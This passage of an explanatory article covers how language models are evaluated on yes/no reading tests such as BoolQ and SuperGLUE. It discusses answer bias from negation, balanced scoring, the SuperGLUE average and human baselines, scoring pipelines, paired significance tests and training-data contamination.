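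This works only if the model interprets the negation correctly. Hasan and colleagues compared two ways of negating the same question and got 52.3% accuracy with "incorrect" or "invalid" but 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, so "yes" becomes ambiguous. Huang and colleagues checked whether the first word of each reply agreed with the rest of its sentence. Under the usual reading of "yes" and "no", the two disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"

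A model that gives the wrong word may still have made the right judgement. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, trained a simple classifier to read judgements from a model's internal activity and measured how often it ranked a true case above a false one (0.5 is chance). On an entailment dataset, negating the question reduced the score to 0.504. After the researchers removed the part of the classifier that responded to how the model had to express its answer, the score was 0.827.

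Letting the model answer in its own words avoids the problem. Huang had models write a free reply to each dilemma and had other models classify the replies. Both judging models found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. A simpler change for a yes/no reading test is to print "(A) Yes (B) No" after the question, which reduced the lean in most cases for three of Song and colleagues' four models. Allowing the answer "unanswerable" also reduced the lean, but it made Qwen drop about 60% of its correct "no" answers to questions it had the knowledge to answer.

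### Balancing the key and reporting both classes

When half of a test's correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", a model gains nothing by leaning towards either. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) balances a set of questions about unfair contract terms in this way, because "no" was the correct answer to 97% of the originals and a program that always said "no" would have scored 97%. Its BoolQ sample kept a 40/60 split between the two answers.

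Balancing BoolQ's 3,200 test items would mean discarding roughly 770 of the "yes" items. Balanced accuracy has the same effect without discarding any data. Neither method removes a model's lean. The imaginary models that lean towards "yes" and "no" would both score 82% on a balanced test, so the score wouldn't show which way either one leans.

Reporting accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" items shows which way a model leans and requires no extra testing. Hasan and colleagues suggest also giving the lower of the two accuracies, which they call the competence floor. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 50% for a coin toss. Only nine of their 29 models scored above 50%, and the best reached 67.5%. The floor is harsher than balanced accuracy, at 69% against 82% for the imaginary models that lean, but neither measure shows the direction of the lean on its own. Readers can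 also calculate balanced accuracy, d′ and c from the two separate accuracies.

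## How are these tests used to compare language models?

A BoolQ score measures how well a model answers yes/no questions, but developers usually want to show that a new model is better at language in general. Benchmark makers therefore combine several tests into one score. GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine tasks about single sentences or pairs of sentences. By July 2019 the best model scored 88.4, above the human score of 87.1, so GLUE left little room to measure further progress. Its successor, SuperGLUE, added tasks with longer texts, including BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD.

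### Eight tasks and one score

Wang and colleagues asked other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 proposals. Each task had to test understanding of English text, have a simple format, and come with public training data under a licence that allowed reuse. A program had to be able to score it in a way that agreed with human judgement. It also had to be too hard for the best systems of the time but manageable for most college-educated English speakers. To check the difficulty, they tested BERT and a group of people on the tasks that met the other conditions, then dropped those that people couldn't do without long training and those that BERT already did well. Eight tasks remained, including the two hardest from GLUE.

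The reading tests supplied questions about whole paragraphs, which GLUE lacked. Wang and colleagues liked MultiRC because a system must judge each answer option separately and draw on several sentences. They also liked that pairing a question with an option fits the other tasks better than copying an answer from the passage does. BERT could handle BoolQ almost as it would an entailment task, by reading two texts and making one judgement.

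The ReCoRD team had used a model to remove easy items. Wang and colleagues similarly used BERT to remove easy datasets, so SuperGLUE was bound to start with a wide gap between BERT's scores and people's.

SuperGLUE's overall score is the plain average of its eight task scores. If a task has two measures, such as F1 and exact match for MultiRC, those are averaged first. Wang and colleagues weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair way to weight them differently. As a result, each answer counts more in a small task. BoolQ has 3,245 test items and the pronoun task WSC has 146, so one WSC answer changes the overall score as much as about 22 BoolQ answers.

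| Task | What the system decides | BERT with extra training (2019) | DeBERTa (December 2020) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes or no, from a passage | 79.0 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| MultiRC | Which options are true | 47.1 | 76.0 | 66.9 |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills the gap | 71.7 | 94.3 | 91.5 |
| CB | Whether a writer is committed to a claim | 87.6 | 96.1 | 97.4 |
| COPA | Which cause or effect is more plausible | 73.8 | 96.8 | 100 |
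| RTE | Whether one text entails another | 79.0 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense twice | 69.5 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| WSC | Which noun a pronoun refers to | 64.3 | 95.9 | 100 |
| Average | | 71.5 | 89.9 | 89.8 |

BERT scored 69.0 when trained only on each task's own items. Training it first on MultiNLI or a similar dataset raised the score to 71.5. Wang and colleagues expected the remaining 18-point gap to human performance to be hard to close.

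### Passing the human estimate

Models took about 19 months to pass the human score on SuperGLUE. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), on December 29, 2020, Microsoft's DeBERTa model reached 89.9, a tenth of a point above the human score. By January 6, 2021, a combination of several DeBERTa models had reached 90.3, and an entry combining T5 and Meena had reached 90.2.

DeBERTa beat people on only three of the eight tasks, BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD. Its leads on those three total 13.3 points, and its deficits on the other five total 12.6. The difference of 0.7, divided by eight, is its lead of about a tenth of a point in the average. MultiRC alone contributed 9.1 points, and people do badly on it partly because of faulty answer keys and conventions they have to guess. If people had scored one point higher on MultiRC, their average would still have been higher than DeBERTa's.

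The result also depends on which tests go into the average. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) divides each model's scores by people's scores and includes SuperGLUE's two diagnostic tests, which the official average leaves out. One covers a range of entailment problems and the other measures gender bias in how models interpret pronouns. By this measure, DeBERTa reached 98.5% to 98.9% of the human level, depending on the type of average. The extra tests explain why it falls below the human level, because on the eight scored tasks alone it stays about 1% ahead, even with a geometric mean, which gives more weight to low scores.

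The DeBERTa paper calls the result a milestone toward general AI but says the model had not reached human-level understanding, because people can combine familiar skills to do a new task with little or no demonstration. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that outscoring people on average does not mean outscoring them on every task, and suggests that SuperGLUE might need harder tasks or a replacement.

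### The objection to general benchmarks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) disputes that such an average measures general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, a room for things found on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

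Raji and colleagues argue that GLUE, SuperGLUE and the image-recognition test ImageNet don't measure progress toward a general ability, because their makers used what was easily available instead of choosing tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability. They contrast these benchmarks with the shared tests that researchers adopted for speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, which were close to the jobs the systems were supposed to do.

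Wang and colleagues chose the eight SuperGLUE tasks by filtering proposals by licence, format and difficulty for BERT. They had no step for deciding which abilities the tasks should cover between them. DeBERTa's lead of a tenth of a point over people therefore depended partly on which tasks were in the set.

Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks like SuperGLUE are useful, and that testing whether what a model learned on one task helps it with others can measure a specific kind of generality. SuperGLUE served that purpose well. It showed that BERT's earlier training on large amounts of text raised its score about 25 points above that of a method that averaged word vectors. SuperGLUE scores are good evidence of which training methods transfer across tasks, but much weaker evidence of how close a model is to human understanding.

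### From a model's output to a score

Researchers trained BERT and DeBERTa on each task's own items, from 250 for CB to about 101,000 for ReCoRD, before testing them. GPT-3, the OpenAI model introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), was tested without this training. Instead, its prompt for each question contained 32 training items with their answers, followed by the new item. GPT-3 roughly matched a trained BERT on BoolQ and MultiRC and came close to the best results of the time on ReCoRD. Researchers now test most language models with prompts like this, which include some worked examples ("few-shot") or none ("zero-shot").

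The tester then has to turn the model's output into an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so one method is to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" without letting the model write anything. Suppose the prompt ends with "Did Ines sell any pears? Answer:", and the model gives "yes" 10%, "no" 30%, and other words the remaining 60%. "Yes" gets 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.30) = 25% of the probability given to the two allowed answers, so the tester records "no".

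The other method is to let the model write a reply and have a program look for the answer in it. In the example, the model would more often than not begin with some other word, perhaps to explain what happened at the market. The explanation might lead it to a better answer than the one that was more probable at the start, or the program might fail to find the answer.

*Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026), a study of models that predict customers' choices, separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of how a program reads the reply. It compares the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" when the model answers at once and when it first writes two to four sentences of reasoning, after which the tester adds the same request for a one-word answer. Only the reasoning differs, so any change in the score comes from it. This method can't be used with models whose providers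 don't disclose the probabilities.

The choice of method can change which model looks better. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* scored two models on a multiple-choice cybersecurity test:

| Model | Probabilities | Written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 86.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% |

On another cybersecurity test, it compared prompts with no examples, with four examples, and with a request for step-by-step reasoning. Across ten models, the median gap between a model's scores on its best and worst prompts was 7 points, and the largest was 40. The scoring program checked only the final line of each reply, so a correct answer anywhere else earned nothing.

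*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes the same problem with a rule that accepted a reply only if it, or its last line, began with the correct letter. When the prompt asked for reasoning, scores on a science test fell sharply. To recover the lost points, the tester can search the replies again with a better program if they were saved. If they weren't, the tester can add "Final answer:" to the model's reasoning and restrict the next output to one of the four letters.

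### How far BoolQ scores move

*BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tested the largest DeBERTa through prompts, without training it on the tasks, and found that worked examples helped only slightly on BoolQ. The model scored 80.8% with no examples, 82.1% with one, and 82.1% with several. Examples helped more across SuperGLUE as a whole, where the average rose from 65.4 to 68.4 and then 69.6. DeBERTa trained on BoolQ had scored 90.4%, about eight points above the best prompted score.

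Instructions unrelated to the question can also matter. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether personality changes a model's judgements. As one check, they put a short instruction before 2,000 BoolQ items. It told the model to decide silently by "objective logic and consistency" or, in another version, by "empathy and personal values", and to follow the required answer format.

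| Model | No instruction | "Logic" instruction | "Empathy" instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.5% | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.6% | 79.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.1% | 82.1% | 82.3% |

The best of the three models lost about four points, and the other two hardly changed. Its score fell by almost the same amount under both instructions even though they are opposites, so the personality itself is unlikely to be the cause. A better explanation is something the instructions share, such as the added text or the emphasis on format. Some of the loss may also not reflect poorer reading, because a program extracted the answers from written replies and marked a reply wrong if it couldn't interpret it.

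The same study gives a more extreme example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A version of Llama 3.2 3B scored 78.5% when the program accepted a reply containing the right number anywhere, and 35.0% in a separate run when it counted only the last number.

A difference of a few points between BoolQ scores from two papers is weak evidence of a difference between the models unless both papers used the same prompt, number of examples and scoring rule.

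### How large a difference could be chance

Even with an identical procedure, a score depends on which questions are in the test. BoolQ's development set has 3,270 questions. For a model that gets 88% of them right, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 3,270), or about 1.1 percentage points either way. On another 3,270 questions of the same kind, the model would probably score between about 87% and 89%.

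If a second model gets 87%, the two intervals overlap. For two separate samples, the error on the difference would be about 1.6 points, so a one-point lead would mean nothing. But both models answered the same questions, and most questions are easy or hard for both. Those questions reveal nothing about which model is better. A paired comparison uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Here is an invented example:

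| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 2,780 | 98 |
| Model A wrong | 65 | 327 |

Model A answers 2,878 questions correctly (88.0%) and Model B answers 2,845 (87.0%). They differ on 163 questions, of which Model A gets 98 right and Model B gets 65. If the models were equally good, each would be right on about half of these, and a split this uneven would occur only about once in 100 tests. The 95% interval for Model A's lead is 1.0 ± 0.8 points, which is half as wide as before and excludes zero.

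The paired interval is narrower only if the models tend to miss the same questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on about 716 questions and the paired interval would be as wide as the unpaired one.

Liu and colleagues used this method and report that Qwen2.5 7B lost 4.05 points with the "logic" instruction, with an interval from 2.85 to 5.25. Treating the two scores as separate samples would have given an interval of about 2.3 points either way, nearly twice as wide. The reported interval implies that only about 150 of the 2,000 answers changed between right and wrong, with roughly 117 getting worse and 36 getting better. Because Liu and colleagues made 18 such comparisons, which raises the chance that one looks significant by luck, they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence. Both of this model's losses on BoolQ were still significant by a wide margin.

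Paired tests require a record of which items each model got right. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) proposes planning such tests in advance to find out how small a change they could detect. It could not demonstrate them on its own trial data because that data included only totals.

Neither interval accounts for the choice of prompt or scoring rule. Adding questions reduces the sampling error but does not reduce a four-point difference caused by an instruction.

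### Test items in the training data

The text a model learned from may include test items, a problem called contamination. The risk is greater for BoolQ's development items, which are public along with their answers, than for the SuperGLUE test items, whose answers Wang and colleagues kept private.

According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a test is no longer suitable for measuring a model if the training text includes both the test items and their answers. The results may still be misleading if it includes only the items. The study searched a large web collection for exact copies of test inputs from GLUE, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and found from under 2% to over 50% of them, depending on the task.

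The method that GPT-3's developers used is looser. They flagged an item if any run of 8 to 13 words in it, depending on the dataset, also occurred in the training text. Two later Google papers, *GLaM* (2021) and *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), applied it to other models:

| Dataset | Items flagged, GLaM | Items flagged, second paper | Accuracy on all items, second paper | Accuracy on unflagged items |
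|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 92% | 23% | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| MultiRC | 69% | 59% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| ReCoRD | 99% | 68% | 4.6% | 4.5% |

The 92% figure for BoolQ is less alarming than it sounds. Each passage is a whole paragraph from Wikipedia, which almost any large training collection contains, and one shared run of words is enough to flag it. A match in the passage doesn't mean that the training text included the searcher's question or the annotator's answer. The model may already know the fact, which is also a problem, but a different one from having memorised the test.

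The accuracy columns are more useful. If seeing the flagged items had helped the model much, it should have done worse on the others, but on BoolQ and MultiRC it did about equally well on both. The second paper singles out ReCoRD because accuracy on it fell by 2.7% in relative terms. The drop was from 4.6% to 4.5%, and random guessing scores 18.6%, so the model wasn't doing the task and the comparison is uninformative. The paper also warns that the unflagged items may differ from the rest in other ways.

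Newer tools can search far more text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built an index of 46 terabytes of internet text. They cut each test item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and calculated the share of pieces that occur in the index. They called an item "clean" if that share was below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% to 80%, and "dirty" above 80%. Of 24 benchmarks, 12 had substantial contamination, with up to 40% of SQuAD affected. For reading tests, though, they searched for the passage and not the question, so SQuAD's figure has the same weakness as BoolQ's.

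Searching for exact copies of a test question misses reworded versions. *BenchMarker* instead has language models judge the results of a web search, assuming that a question available online is probably in some model's training text. This method was significantly more accurate than searching for exact copies.

These methods don't measure how much contamination raises a score. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by inserting items from seven tests, including BoolQ, into the training text of small models. They kept 10,000 other items out and compared accuracy on the two groups. A model with 774 million parameters got 49% of the unseen items right, 65% of those it had seen four times, and 96% of those it had seen 144 times.

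The advantage from seeing test items in training faded as models trained further on other text. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. Bordt and colleagues found that a small model lost its advantage after training on another five times that amount, even for items it had seen 144 times. In a separate test with the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo, seeing each item four times raised accuracy by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training.

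This is reassuring about a few stray copies early in training, since many current models train on far more than the recommended amount of data. It is less reassuring about popular tests, because models best remembered items that recurred throughout training, as a dataset copied by many websites is likely to do. The experiments also don't cover the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions.

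A model may also have been trained on the task without seeing the test items. *Task Contamination* (2023) argues that this makes "few-shot" a misleading name, because the model may have seen many more examples than the few in its prompt. Successive GPT-3 versions scored 55.8%, 79.5%, 87.1% and 88.4% on BoolQ. Training on the task could explain part of this rise, but the later versions were also better in other ways, and we can't separate these effects using the scores alone. One model in the paper scored 37.9%, almost exactly what it would get by always answering "no".

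### Who still uses BoolQ

BoolQ is still common in papers on small models and new training methods, where scores are low enough to leave room for improvement. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) developed a way to train models on separate machines connected over the internet. They list 21 BoolQ scores for models with up to about nine billion parameters. The scores range from 55.8% to 79.3%, and nine are below 62.2%, the score for always answering "yes".

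Some comparisons therefore don't show whether a model reads better. One step of the new method raised a small model's score from 53.9% to 61.0%, which the paper counts as a notable improvement. But both scores are below the majority baseline, the score for always answering "yes", so a model could make the same gain by saying "yes" more often, without reading any better. Reporting accuracy on "yes" and "no" items separately would show whether this happened.

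The top scores leave almost no room for improvement. The entry that combined T5 and Meena had scored 91.3% on the test items by January 2021, and the highest score on the later leaderboard described above was 92.4%. A perfect reader would score only about 95.5% because of errors in the answer key. The remaining three points amount to about 100 questions, too few to rank today's strongest models, and many of those questions are ambiguous. The leading laboratories mostly compare their models on harder or longer work, such as mathematics, software engineering and tasks with many steps.

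A test on which models already score close to the maximum can still show whether a model has got worse. Developers often compress a model, for example by storing each of its numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and then need to check that it still works. A paired comparison on BoolQ, which compares the original and compressed versions question by question, works well for this because the two will agree on most questions. If compression changes whether the answer is right on 2% of the questions, a test on all 3,270 has about an 80% chance of detecting a net loss of 0.7 percentage points.

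Liu and colleagues used BoolQ as a check of this kind. They trained two new versions of each model, one to prefer logical answers and one to prefer empathetic ones, and wanted to confirm that the new versions had kept their basic abilities. BoolQ scores hardly changed except for Llama 3.2 3B, and for that model they were a poor guide to what had happened. The researchers also tested the models on Circa, in which a model decides whether an indirect reply to a yes/no question means yes, no, "it depends" or something unclear.

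| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | BoolQ | Circa |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 58.5% |
| Trained to prefer logic | 71.3% | 70.5% |
| Trained to prefer empathy | 75.2% | 23.6% |

The empathetic version scored 35 points lower on Circa than the original, mainly because it labeled 72% of the replies unclear, but its BoolQ score rose slightly. Judged on BoolQ alone, it would have seemed slightly better at reading.
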